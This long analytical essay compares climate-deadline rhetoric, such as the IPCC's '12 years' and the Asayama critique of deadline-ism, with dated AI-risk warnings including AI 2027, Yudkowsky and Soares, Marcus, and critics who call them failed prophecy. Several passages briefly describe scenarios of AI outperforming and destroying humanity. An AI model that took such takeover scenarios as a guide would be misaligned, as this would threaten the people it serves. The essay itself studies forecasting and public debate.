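| At least $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion in 2018 |
| A green bond market over ten times its 2016 size of $81 billion | Perhaps $255 billion in 2019 |

He found that no milestone had been met and none was on course. The milestones for land and heavy industry consisted largely of plans and policies, which he could not measure. Emissions did fall in 2020, but only because of the coronavirus, and by mid-June they had recovered to 5% below the 2019 average. They have since risen above their 2019 level.

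It is harder to say whether the warning itself was wrong. Reynolds noticed that the article used phrases such as "almost unattainable" and said that negligence until 2020 "may" fatally wound the world. It named no consequence that anyone could check for in 2021. Some of the milestones were reached late. In 2023, renewables passed 30% of the world's electricity and electric cars passed 15% of sales. These late arrivals fit the defence of deadlines as planning tools better than they fit the article's title, which gave the world three years.

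### What the 2018 report set off

Asayama and colleagues themselves write that the "12 years" headlines sparked calls for radical action, including the Green New Deal in the United States, the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion's civil disobedience and the UK Parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. If so, this is the best available evidence that deadlines move people to act, but the chronology only partly supports the claim.

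Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the IPCC report. Hulme (2019), one of the five authors, pointed this out a few weeks later in *Is it too late (to stop dangerous climate change)?*, an editorial for a climate journal. The founders of Extinction Rebellion had started organising that spring. The strikes spread around the world after the report, and the slogan may well have helped. But Thunberg also relied on the carbon budget. Asayama (2021), in *Threshold, budget and deadline*, quotes her call for an economics based on "a rapidly declining and extremely limited remaining carbon budget".

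The connection is much clearer for the Green New Deal, a plan to combine emissions cuts with social reform. Its champion in Congress, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, said in January 2019 that young people believed the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change, and her resolution the next month cited the IPCC's findings. In May 2019, British MPs also cited the IPCC in a motion that declared a climate emergency based on its finding that emissions had to fall by about 45% by 2030.

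The IPCC report had some influence on net-zero laws, but the "12 years" slogan had little. The UK government asked its climate advisers about a net-zero target within days of the report's release, and Parliament wrote the target into law in June 2019. The law's deadline is 2050, which matches the IPCC's date for net zero and is unrelated to the 12-year figure. Sweden had already legislated in 2017 for net zero by 2045.

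Nobody can say how many of these decisions would have followed a report without a memorable year in it. Hayes, a critic of emergency rhetoric, gives that rhetoric part of the credit for recent political action, "or at least talk of" it. Myles Allen, who had criticised the slogan, wrote to the strikers during the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow that they seemed to have made more impact in a couple of years than he had in three decades (Allen (2021), in *COP26*). But he was praising the strikers, who might have done as well with a different slogan.

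### Why five researchers called deadlines dangerous

Asayama and colleagues argued in Nature Climate Change in July 2019 that deadline-ism, the habit of treating a fixed date as the point after which climate action is too late, would backfire. Most of their reasons concern what politicians do when they run short of time.

Politicians can move a climate deadline instead of cutting emissions to meet it. One way is to allow overshoot, in which the world passes 1.5°C and later cools by removing CO2 from the air. The carbon budget then has two possible end dates, the year the temperature first crosses the limit and the much later year it returns. A government that picks the later date gains decades and avoids admitting failure.

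That loophole already existed in 2019, because researchers had published many overshoot scenarios, and the authors predicted only that politicians would use it. In October 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that overshooting 1.5°C had become inevitable, so the language, at least, has changed as they expected. It is less clear that deadlines were to blame. Emissions stayed high, so politicians would have needed the same excuse even if nobody had ever converted the temperature limit into a year.

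The authors worried more about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, for example with particles sprayed into the upper air. It could stop warming quickly without any cut in emissions. They describe this as borrowing time, a loan the world can repay only by removing CO2 on a huge scale. Otherwise the spraying has to go on indefinitely. Hayes explains that this is risky because the hidden warming would arrive in a rapid jolt if the spraying stopped.

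The authors support the claim that tight deadlines make people borrow recklessly with psychological research by Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir. In laboratory games, players who were short of time or turns borrowed too heavily from later rounds. Applying this result to governments is a guess, and the article contains no example of a government drawn to geoengineering by a deadline. Hulme came a little closer to providing one when he quoted a director of a Harvard geoengineering project, who called the idea terrifying and added that climate change was terrifying too. She was arguing from fear, but she mentioned no date.

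Their next objection is that deadlines license emergency politics. Declaring an emergency calls for action without specifying which action, so anyone can use the word, including people who want geoengineering or more authoritarian government. They could point to the emergency declarations that began in the months after the IPCC report, but the abuse was only a prediction, which they presented as the worst case. Hayes adds examples of people who wanted to set democracy aside for the climate, among them the scientist James Lovelock, but those date from 2007 and 2009, long before the slogan. In Britain the emergency motion had no legal force. But the House of Commons approved the net-zero law after a debate of about 90 minutes and without a vote, which is the kind of thin deliberation the critics had in mind.

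They also argued that a countdown narrows policy to a single measure of success, so policies that "hit the numbers" win praise while justice and sustainability are neglected. This argument, which Asayama developed in 2021, again rests on the psychology of scarcity. People who lack time or money concentrate better on the pressing problem, which Mullainathan and Shafir call a focus dividend, but they neglect whatever seems less urgent. Asayama allowed that the 12-year slogan might have produced such a dividend. As an example of the neglect, he described campaigns to leave the least economical fossil fuels in the ground. That rule is efficient, but some of the poorest countries may want to extract those reserves for their own development.

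His paper also contains the best counterexample. He says the Green New Deal arose from the urgency of the 12-year rhetoric, and he praises it for bringing health care, housing and a job guarantee into climate policy. In that case, the deadline did not narrow its supporters' attention much.

The 2019 article gives no evidence for two further claims. One is that talk of deadlines will "only ever resonate" with people who already worry about the climate, and will alienate others whose support a lasting policy needs. The article makes this claim without qualification, although researchers have studied how audiences react to frightening messages and could have tested it.

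The other is the false-alarm effect, which the paper treats as more fundamental. Clocks and deadlines suggest a cliff edge, and when the date passes without a disaster, people may stop believing climate scientists. The paper says this "might" happen, but part of it already had, without any date passing. Within a week of the IPCC report, The Weekly Sift's *The Media is Failing Us on Climate Change* (2018) quoted a National Review article complaining that campaigners "change the deadline and try again" whenever doom fails to persuade. So opponents of climate policy use old deadlines against new ones, but an article in a hostile magazine doesn't show whether the undecided public reacts the same way.

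The five ended by demanding that the IPCC publicly challenge the claim that science gives the world only 12 years. The panel prefers to inform policy without recommending any, but the five argued that its report had helped create the slogan and that its silence looked like approval. They expected activists to accuse the panel of playing politics, but argued that its work was already political.

Several of the panel's authors, including Allen and James Skea, had spoken up as individuals. But when the panel itself released its report on cutting emissions in 2022, it posted the message "We can halve emissions by 2030", which Carbon Brief's *Media response to 2022 IPCC report suggests shift to ‘solutions-based reporting’* reproduces. The message kept the 2030 date but left out the threat. Skea, who co-chaired that report, also said it was "now or never" for 1.5°C, and according to Climate Foresight's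 *Global media reactions to the IPCC’s mitigation report* the phrase dominated the coverage. A year later, as the panel's new chair, he told German reporters that the world would not end if it warmed by more than 1.5°C, and that constant talk of extinction paralyses people. This was close to what the five had asked for four years earlier.

### Allen's bill and Hulme's objections to "too late"

Allen recalled in *Why 1.5° C Matters* (2023) that he had led the opening chapter of the 2018 report with Pauline Dube of the University of Botswana. In his 2019 article he worried about both the slogan's arithmetic and its effect on its audience. A colleague's 11-year-old had come home in tears after hearing that civilisation might not last long enough for her to have children. Allen wrote that even if warming did reach 1.5°C in 2030, the extra quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to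 most of the striking teenagers, who would be taxpayers by then, and he asked what they would think.

He supported the strikes but wanted the strikers to be angry about something else, because he saw climate change as "a festering injustice" more than an emergency. He suggested that young people multiply their parents' yearly emissions, about seven tonnes of fossil CO2 for the average European, by £200 a tonne and ask for the result to go into a trust fund. That comes to £1,400 per parent per year. Because the demand recurs every year, it has no deadline that could pass and discredit it.

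Allen also appealed to the abolition of slavery, which campaigners won by attacking an injustice and not by inventing tolerable limits. The comparison supports the moral argument well, but it is weaker as an argument against dates. Although the campaign had no countdown, the abolition act that the British Parliament passed in 1833 took effect on a set day in August 1834 and gave further dates for ending the forced "apprenticeship" that replaced slavery.

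Hulme went further than Allen. He commissioned nine essays on whether it was "too late" to stop dangerous climate change, and in his introduction he objected to such talk on four grounds. He argued that it misrepresents the science, which gives probabilities rather than a sharp threshold. It frightens people into paralysis or into accepting reckless measures, as he thought fear after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led Americans to accept the invasion of Iraq. It implies that science can settle political questions. It also leaves moral questions unsettled, because people suffering today may have a stronger claim than future generations. He took this last point to an extreme, writing that even a real threat of human extinction would not by itself oblige people to prevent it. Few readers will accept that, but his concern for people already suffering does not depend on it.

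His remark that "you can't do it by science alone", about setting a policy deadline, seems right, and the 2020 turning point is a good illustration. But that does not mean nobody should set one. Several of the essayists preferred other questions. Carol Farbotko asked for whom it might be too late, since some climate solutions can harm people who are already excluded from wealth and rights. Navroz Dubash wanted countries to concentrate on what their current policies achieve and worry less about whether their promises add up. After the Glasgow summit, Hulme (2021), in *COP26*, repeated Dubash's warning that a focus on numbers alone "creates incentives for gaming pledges". Watching trends would make gaming harder, but a government still needs some target to know whether emissions are falling fast enough.

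### Replies from the defenders

Dierickx (2019), in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, asked why anyone would object to a deadline when climate politics already revolves around a temperature target. This is a stronger reply than it looks, because a temperature limit can be converted into a carbon budget and then a date, so anyone who accepts the limit has already accepted a date of some kind. Asayama seems to agree, because by 2021 he was criticising the temperature threshold and the carbon budget along with the deadline, as three metaphors of scarcity. He wanted to replace them with a language of "emancipation" and care, and he admired Pope Francis's 2015 letter on the environment for treating climate change as a moral question about how people live. That language seems hard to turn into policy, such as a plan for closing power stations.

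Sou replied that the objections of Asayama and colleagues would apply to any deadline, including one for a mortgage, a doctoral thesis or a wedding. With a mortgage, though, a bank sets the date, the borrower agrees to it, and both know what happens if the borrower misses a payment. No one has the bank's role for the climate, and in 2018 few people agreed on what "12 years" required or what would follow if the world missed the deadline.

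Others complained that the critics made climate change sound too gentle. Asayama and colleagues had written that its effects were likely to be "intermittent, slow and gradual", and Allen had denied that climate dragons lie beyond 1.5°C. A reply to Allen on the blog Tax Research UK found it bizarre that he left out tipping points, thresholds past which a part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. The writer noted that a trust fund cannot put methane back into frozen ground. In November 2019 Timothy Lenton and other scientists argued in Nature that tipping points help define a climate emergency. They noted that the IPCC once expected such changes only above 5°C of warming and now thought that some could begin between 1°C and 2°C (Lenton (2019), in *Tipping points too risky to bet against*).

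Tipping points are a serious objection to any picture of smooth, gradual harm. They are weaker support for deadlines, because scientists estimate them as uncertain temperature ranges, and converting a temperature into a year adds a second uncertainty. A government can reasonably conclude that every tenth of a degree adds risk and that it should hurry, but not that 2030 is the last chance.

The sharpest disagreement is over what happens when a deadline is missed. Sou thought little would be lost, because people often finish late what they would never have finished without a deadline, and planners can set a new date and carry on. If sceptics attacked scientists because the world had not ended, Sou would put up with that and blame governments for the delay. Reynolds, of Legal Planet, drew the opposite lesson from 2020. He argued that supporters who believe they have passed a point of no return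 may give up, and that opponents will use the failure against campaigners, especially if they extend the deadline.

Both can be right, because they are talking about different kinds of deadline. A government that promised to halve emissions by 2030 and managed it by 2036 has still done something useful and can say so, but a campaigner who called 2030 the last chance to save the world cannot honestly name a new year in 2031. The Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has kept since 1947, avoids this problem because its minutes to midnight represent a panel's judgement of the danger rather than a real date, though this also means people can't use it to plan.

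A dated warning can say in advance what missing the date would mean. Live Science's *Are We Really Running Out of Time to Stop Climate Change?* treats 2030 as a big deadline but explains that missing it would not make society suddenly collapse. Instead, conditions would keep getting worse and become harder to reverse. Readers of that warning would have no reason to feel deceived if society were still standing in 2031, though such a warning is also much less likely to become a protest slogan.

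## Arguments over putting dates on AI warnings

People who warn about advanced AI also disagree about whether to name a year. They make many of the same arguments as climate scientists but seldom mention climate. Most people who compare the two are critics who think both sets of warnings are false.

### Publishing the year you believe

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027 and soon far outperform people. In his introduction for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo recalled that he had meant to extend his 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", to AGI and beyond, but he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. Kokotajlo was admitting to his own reticence, whereas Hansen had to infer his colleagues' reticence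 from private conversations.

The authors called themselves highly uncertain and hoped only that the story would resemble reality enough to help people prepare. Writing a story month by month forces its authors to decide what has to happen before what, and readers can see exactly where they disagree. On the scenario's website, the authors added that publishing predictions that could prove wrong would let people judge years later who had been right.

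They also thought it was honest. When a critic wondered whether the authors had picked an early date to scare people, Kokotajlo answered that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers argue, agreed that people who expect AGI soon should say so loudly. Others can then treat the problem as urgent, and the forecaster can admit the mistake if nothing happens.

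Honesty is a good reason to publish a forecast but a weaker reason to put a single year on the cover, because a full spread of probabilities gives the public more information. Each detail added to a forecast can also only lower the chance that all of it comes true. If ten things must happen in turn, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all ten is about 11%. Yet psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one.

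The title "AI 2027" drew criticism even from people who fear AI more than Kokotajlo does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about AI for more than two decades, wrote that it meant "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". Kokotajlo replied that the team, which had chosen the title by survey, would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected in time. Kokotajlo's own first choice, "What 2027 Looks Like", also contained the year, because he saw the scenario as a sequel to his 2021 forecast. In hindsight he thought only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. Another participant in the exchange thought the attention justified including the year. A third doubted that it mattered, arguing that nobody would hold the title against the team if AI was plainly extraordinary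 by the end of 2027, and that "AI 2029" would not have helped them if it wasn't.

That reply does not account for the years in between. Newspapers treated the group's later revisions as news, and in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in the coverage. Kokotajlo (2026) reminded readers in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the group had promised to update its forecasts in both directions.

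Hansen's lesson from climate science fits this position. He argued that experts who keep alarming conclusions to themselves leave the public unprepared. Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not cite the climate precedent and base their case on the success of his 2021 forecast.

### Warning without a year

Like Hansen, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, are bold about the outcome but do not say when it will happen. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* defends talking openly about extinction, and *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* explains why they give no year.

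Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls from hard ones. A physicist can see that a technology is possible and will matter a great deal without knowing when someone will build it. In 1939 Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, helped warn the US government about atomic weapons, but he could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares put the arrival of dangerous AI in the same class, and conclude that governments must act while they are still uncertain or they will not act at all.

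One argument is that people forecast years badly. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's date for the first truly general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. Forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI won one in July 2025. In 1903 the New York Times suggested that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years, about two months before the Wright brothers flew.

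All three examples concern things that came, or seemed to be coming, sooner than people expected. Predictions that were too early are just as easy to find, and Yudkowsky made one himself. According to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), he once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". If dates are hard calls, a long wait is as possible as a short one, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the wait might last another ten years.

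Critics inside the AI safety community say that Yudkowsky still names dates, but less openly. He has a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that runs to 2030, and he once tweeted that young children might not live to see kindergarten. One critic thought such remarks implied a median between 2028 and 2030, and complained that Yudkowsky avoided the blame that people get for publishing one. The complaint is fair, because "React soon" only makes sense if AI might arrive soon, so the warning contains a rough date that nobody can score.

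The date in an AI warning does not need to be precise. Suppose an international agreement takes four years to negotiate and enforce. A government that sees a 40% chance of dangerous AI within four years has good reason to begin now, and it hardly matters whether its median estimate is 2031 or 2035.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, has made a similar argument about policy. She wants an indefinite pause on developing the most powerful models and thinks this is right on almost any timeline. She argues that a campaigner's plan is too fragile if every new forecast changes it. She has seen people drop projects that would have had the most effect around 2029 for rushed, worse ones, as though nothing finished after the median forecast year would count. She also finds that dates make newcomers panic and lead people to quibble about the forecast.

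In reply, another writer said that empirical forecasts had already drawn governments' attention to AGI, and that a specific date can dispel a vague feeling that AI is inevitable and nothing can be done. Elmore's case also depends more on timing than she acknowledges, because a pause has drawbacks. A five-year pause just before dangerous systems arrive may improve safety a great deal. If those systems are forty years away, a pause begun today delays useful products and may lose political support long before it is needed.

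A warning can look foolish later even if it gives no year. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, quoted the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Morgenthau gave no year, but Mueller thinks his certainty still made him less credible as time passed. A bold title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* runs the same risk, though its prediction is conditional on someone building the AI.

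In the climate debate, Asayama and colleagues thought that a public date falsely makes an uncertain danger look like a cliff edge. Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar position on AI, but their precedents are the atomic bomb and the aeroplane rather than climate.

### Capabilities instead of years

A warning can also be tied to something AI systems will be able to do instead of a date. For example, a government might promise to require outside inspections once a system can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. The promise still holds if progress slows, and it takes effect sooner if progress speeds up. Several AI companies have safety policies like this, which list abilities that call for stronger safeguards.

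The same idea works for deciding when to relax. One LessWrong user who disliked setting a year for this suggested watching for the end of what he called the compute overhang. Companies can now train larger systems by spending more on chips, but at some point they will need the world to build many more chip factories, and progress may slow markedly. He thought that would be a better time to reconsider than any fixed date.

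Conditions of this kind can also produce false alarms. In 2023 the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, classed models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, and said that those trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations could threaten humanity's survival if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model that was probably above the lower figure, and no disaster followed. The Future Society had used training operations as an easily measured stand-in for ability, and set the threshold too low.

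Measuring ability directly is also difficult, because people may disagree about whether a system has reached the threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a May 2025 New York Times article that denied there was hard evidence of AI recognising irony, though tests had shown AI systems doing it since at least late 2024. They think there is a strong chance that nobody will know dangerous AI is close until it is too late to respond. If they are right, governments would have to set a threshold well below the dangerous level for it to be useful, which brings back the risk of a false alarm.

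A capability threshold is the AI equivalent of a temperature limit. Supporters of capability thresholds argue from how AI develops, without drawing on the climate precedent, but Dierickx's point against Asayama applies to them too. Someone who knows the threshold and the rate of progress can work out a date, just as physicists can from the 1.5°C limit, and journalists are likely to print it.

### Marcus and the own goal

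The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), agrees that society should work much harder on AI safety. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), he argued that people who announced that AGI was imminent had wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead.

Marcus thinks they gave the AI companies free publicity. By announcing that language models would soon transform the world, they helped the companies get rich on an unkept promise. They also helped persuade the White House that the models were vital to the nation, which fed talk of a race with China. Marcus connects this to a quarrel in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without a human in control. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI, which signed what Marcus considers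 a weak contract. He adds that melodrama about the future has drawn attention away from present harms such as cybercrime and fake pornography, and that the public may have stopped listening by the time true AGI arrives.

Marcus offers little evidence for the chain of causes, and says only that hype was "perhaps in part" to blame in Hegseth's case. The companies' executives were making similar predictions, and their products had hundreds of millions of users. A defence secretary could want such a tool without having read anything by people who fear it.

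The publicity and the race would be a problem even if the early dates were right. If AGI arrives in 2028, a person who predicted that in 2025 was correct but may still have encouraged companies to hurry. The loss of trust happens only if the dates are wrong. Marcus based his view that they were wrong on his own judgement that language models were nowhere near AGI, which he supported with a list of weaknesses from the summer of 2025 that included poor reasoning and made-up facts. If that judgement turns out to be mistaken, his own warning against alarm will have misled people.

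Warnings can also attract publicity without naming a year. MIRI's early warnings gave no such date, yet Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with a critical part in the decision to start the company, according to a LessWrong review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The reviewer, who is sympathetic to them, wrote that the warnings had "backfired spectacularly", because readers concluded that anything so dangerous must be valuable and that they should build it before someone else did. An early date probably makes this worse by leading investors to think that the technology is close. Schellnhuber hoped that investors would fulfil his timetable for cutting emissions, but investors who fulfilled a timetable for dangerous AI would bring the danger forward.

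Marcus makes no climate comparison, but his fear about the boy who cried wolf is the false-alarm effect that Asayama and colleagues warned of.

### Crying wolf, and a date for reconsidering

People inside the AI safety community had the same fear before Marcus did. In 2023, after leading scientists and company heads had publicly called AI an extinction risk, one member worried that the campaign might have been "too successful too soon". If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, he wrote, people in 2028 would see useful products and some ordinary harms, and the 2023 warnings would look silly, "like Limits to Growth all over again". Campaigners would then lose credibility at the worst moment, just as the dangerous period was starting. He wanted them to say plainly that nobody knew when such AI would come, that it might well take over a decade, and that some choices could not wait.

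His comparison shows that a warning's actual date may matter little to its reputation. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that used a computer model of population, industry and resources, concluded that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if trends continued. That period runs until 2072, but people already cite the book as a failed prophecy.

Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things through the 2030s, so nobody would think the warnings foolish. A sceptic in the same discussion answered that impressive and useful products would make AI look harmless. Some people may react the first way and others the second.

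By the end of 2024 the complaint had spread beyond the AI safety community. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, said at a conference that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because new systems kept coming out without ending the world. An AI safety writer then asked publicly for specific predictions of AI disaster that had failed, and found none that met her standard. Many of the accusations were about proposals to regulate models of a certain size, but proposing regulation is not the same as predicting that those models will cause a catastrophe. Other critics ignored the dates people had given. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak about the risks, had said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might come in 5 to 20 years, a forecast nobody can call false until 2043. The safety writer said that if transformative AI has not appeared within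 ten years, it will be fair to say that the community cried wolf.

In June 2025 a LessWrong post called *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed an earlier check. Its author had belonged to the community since 2011 and supported the current campaign, including the Yudkowsky and Soares book. He suggested that if the situation in 2028 felt "basically like it does today", the community should stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an advance instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level, which investors use because it is hard to admit a loss when it comes.

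He expected people to say in 2028 that AGI was slightly delayed but still imminent. He also thought decades of frightening people had led to burnout and had sometimes excused bad behaviour. His parents had lived through warnings of unbreathable air, population collapse, the Y2K computer bug and climate change, and saw each new alarm as more of the same. He did not fully share their view, but he suspected that some of the dread about AI came from inner distress and would persist whatever the evidence.

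The post's main weakness is its condition, since the author admitted that he could not say precisely what "like today" meant and asked readers to help. He also saw that a warning can change what it predicts, so if 2027 passes quietly, some will say that *AI 2027* itself prevented the disaster. He wanted people to write down beforehand what they would expect to see in each case. The first commenter objected to the year because most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, so a quiet 2028 would tell them almost nothing. He was right about the forecast, but the proposal is still useful because it asks the people who issue warnings to accept a deadline themselves.

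People also lose interest in undated warnings. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described how the public had moved on from the extinction warnings of 2023 and started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. This happened without any predicted date having passed. The subject came back in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he posted that those developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The magazine noted that such claims were old and wondered why this one had made such an impact. His date may have helped, but so may his resignation and the public's growing unease about AI.

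### AI as the latest failed prophecy

Critics who have heard many predictions of disaster doubt the AI warnings for that reason alone. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, published in the right-leaning newsletter The Dossier, called AI alarm "the climate template, reproduced almost line for line". In this account, activists predict a catastrophe, demand sweeping powers for the state and set a new date when the old one passes. The article supports the claim by naming people who appear in both campaigns, including the climate writer Bill McKibben, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the keepers of the Doomsday Clock. The *No sacred cows* columnist in The Spectator Australia likewise found it suspicious that prophets of AI disaster had appeared just as demand for climate alarm collapsed.

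The Dossier tests its argument on jobs. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's committee published a report warning that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million US jobs in a decade. In response, the article cites researchers at Yale and Anthropic who found no clear rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. The data are relevant, but they cover the start of a period that ends in 2035. The article also complains that the dates keep passing without the disaster, then calls such prophecies impossible to falsify. A single prediction can't be both proven wrong and impossible to falsify, but a movement can have both faults if it replaces each failed date with a vaguer one.

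The American opinion site Issues & Insights responded to Coxon in an editorial, *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), which put his words beside old predictions by Greta Thunberg and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Roger Partridge (2026) made the same argument about jobs, using Ehrlich and the writer Jeremy Rifkin as examples. The predictions look less alike once their missing conditions are restored.

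| Warning | Used by | What it said | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich, 1970 | Issues & Insights | 100 to 200 million people would starve to death each year for ten years | Famines killed a few million people in the whole decade |
| President Carter, 1977 | Issues & Insights | The world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s if consumption kept rising 5% a year | Consumption rose more slowly, and companies found more oil |
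| Rifkin, 1995 | Partridge | Within a generation, automation would leave most of the world's workers without work | Global unemployment is about 5% |
| Thunberg, 2018 | Issues & Insights | A scientist was warning that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years | People still use them, but the warning gave no year for the end of humanity |
| Coxon, 2026 | Issues & Insights | People building AI believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Nobody can say yet |

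Ehrlich and Rifkin forecast events, and their forecasts failed. Thunberg repeated a deadline for action, and the editorial omits the condition that began Carter's sentence. The editorial also places "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade" at the top as if Coxon had written it, but the text below quotes his actual words, which report what other people believe could happen.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions among the panics that proved wrong, because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. But that figure counts only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was much closer to the truth than anyone who had ignored him.

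Mueller lists failed predictions of war, from the 1920s belief that the next war would wipe out European civilisation to Morgenthau's certainty that a nuclear war would come, but his better objection is to warnings stated as probabilities. Some people now put the chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade at 10%, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, has said it is higher. Mueller points out that if everyone is still here in ten years, those who said 10% can claim to have been 90% right.

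Mueller is correct that a single forecast of a small chance of disaster is almost impossible to refute. If one person puts the chance over ten years at 10% and another at 0.1%, ten quiet years are 90% likely on the first view and 99.9% likely on the second. Someone who started out equally confident in both views would be only about 53% confident in the second after those ten years. But the same is true of any honest estimate of a small risk, including a fire insurer's estimate for one house. Critics can hold forecasters to account by scoring many forecasts together or, if the forecasters publish dated steps on the way to the disaster, by checking those steps. Mueller's complaint is therefore a reason to prefer the kind of detailed forecast that Kokotajlo publishes.

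Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, made the most direct comparison with climate science. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), he grouped *AI 2027* with Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, *The Limits to Growth* and simulations of climate disaster. He is more sympathetic to climate activists than to people who warn about AI, but he thinks both use computed curves to make their fears look objective, cite the predictions that came true and ignore the others. Drawing on the scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Daniel Sarewitz, he argues that such forecasts shut ordinary people out of decisions about values, and that each side can always find more uncertainty to argue over. Hulme had objected to "too late" on similar grounds.

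Recht also regards *AI 2027* as a design document, because it draws on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives whose companies are spending trillions of dollars to make it come true. The scenario has two endings, and few people at those companies would agree that they want the one in which humanity dies. Still, nobody was spending trillions to cause the famines that Ehrlich predicted. If the companies are trying to build what the forecasters describe, the failure of earlier prophecies is weak evidence about whether they will succeed.

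The list of failed predictions is also limited as evidence, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of human extinction. People would therefore see a perfect record of survival whether the risks had been large or small, though this does not make any particular warning likely to be correct. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, which also treats AI as the newest in a series of imagined catastrophes, concedes that each prediction must be judged on its own reasoning. The Guardian reviewer wrote of Yudkowsky that a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

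Some predicted disasters also fail to happen because people act on the warnings. The Y2K bug caused little trouble in January 2000 after programmers had spent years correcting dates in old software. According to Palladium, fear after the First World War that modern weapons would end civilisation helped produce the League of Nations and a treaty that limited warships. But neither prevented the Second World War, and critics are right to be wary of anyone who counts every year without a disaster as a success.

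### McKibben's opposite lesson

McKibben published *The End of Nature*, one of the first books about global warming for general readers, in 1989. In 2023 he signed a Center for AI Safety statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. The Dossier presents this as adding to his "catalog of apocalypses", but it also quotes him as saying that, since the world had failed to heed early warnings about the climate, "it would be smart to actually think this one through". When an interviewer from Scientific American asked whether he was being too alarmist about AI and human genetic engineering, he replied that people had said so about climate change for years and he wished they had been right, but "if anything, we've been under-alarmist about it."

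He is the clearest example of someone worried about AI who draws the climate comparison himself. The Dossier quotes writers at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists who also call the failure to heed climate warnings a lesson for AI. Their lesson is close to Hansen's. The early warnings were broadly right about the warming, and the harm from ignoring them has grown every year since.

McKibben's evidence is also selective. He cites one warning that came true, the critics cite several that did not, and nobody in this argument has counted how often serious warnings by experts prove correct. Climate is a better precedent for his argument than for The Dossier's, since temperatures have followed the early projections fairly closely. But that is evidence about climate scientists, who could test their models against measured warming before anyone had to trust them about the next century.

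Hansen's lesson favours warning early, but it gives little support to naming a year. The dated forecasts he made in 1981 came true on time, yet global emissions kept rising.

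## What became of dated climate warnings

Critics can name many climate warnings that failed, but few people have tried to count them. *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2019) collects 79 statements, the earliest from around the first Earth Day in 1970, in which public figures predicted a climate catastrophe. Rode and Fischbeck found the statements through internet searches and went back to the original text of each one. By the end of 2020, the dates in 48 of the 79 had passed, and none of those catastrophes had happened.

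The average predicted time until catastrophe has hardly changed in that time. According to the university's announcement, it was 22 years for the 11 predictions made before 2000 and 21 years for the 68 later ones. A physical limit should get closer as the years pass. The steady gap suggests that many speakers chose a date near enough to worry people and far enough off to be believable, though the predictions concerned different dangers and the averages can't prove it.

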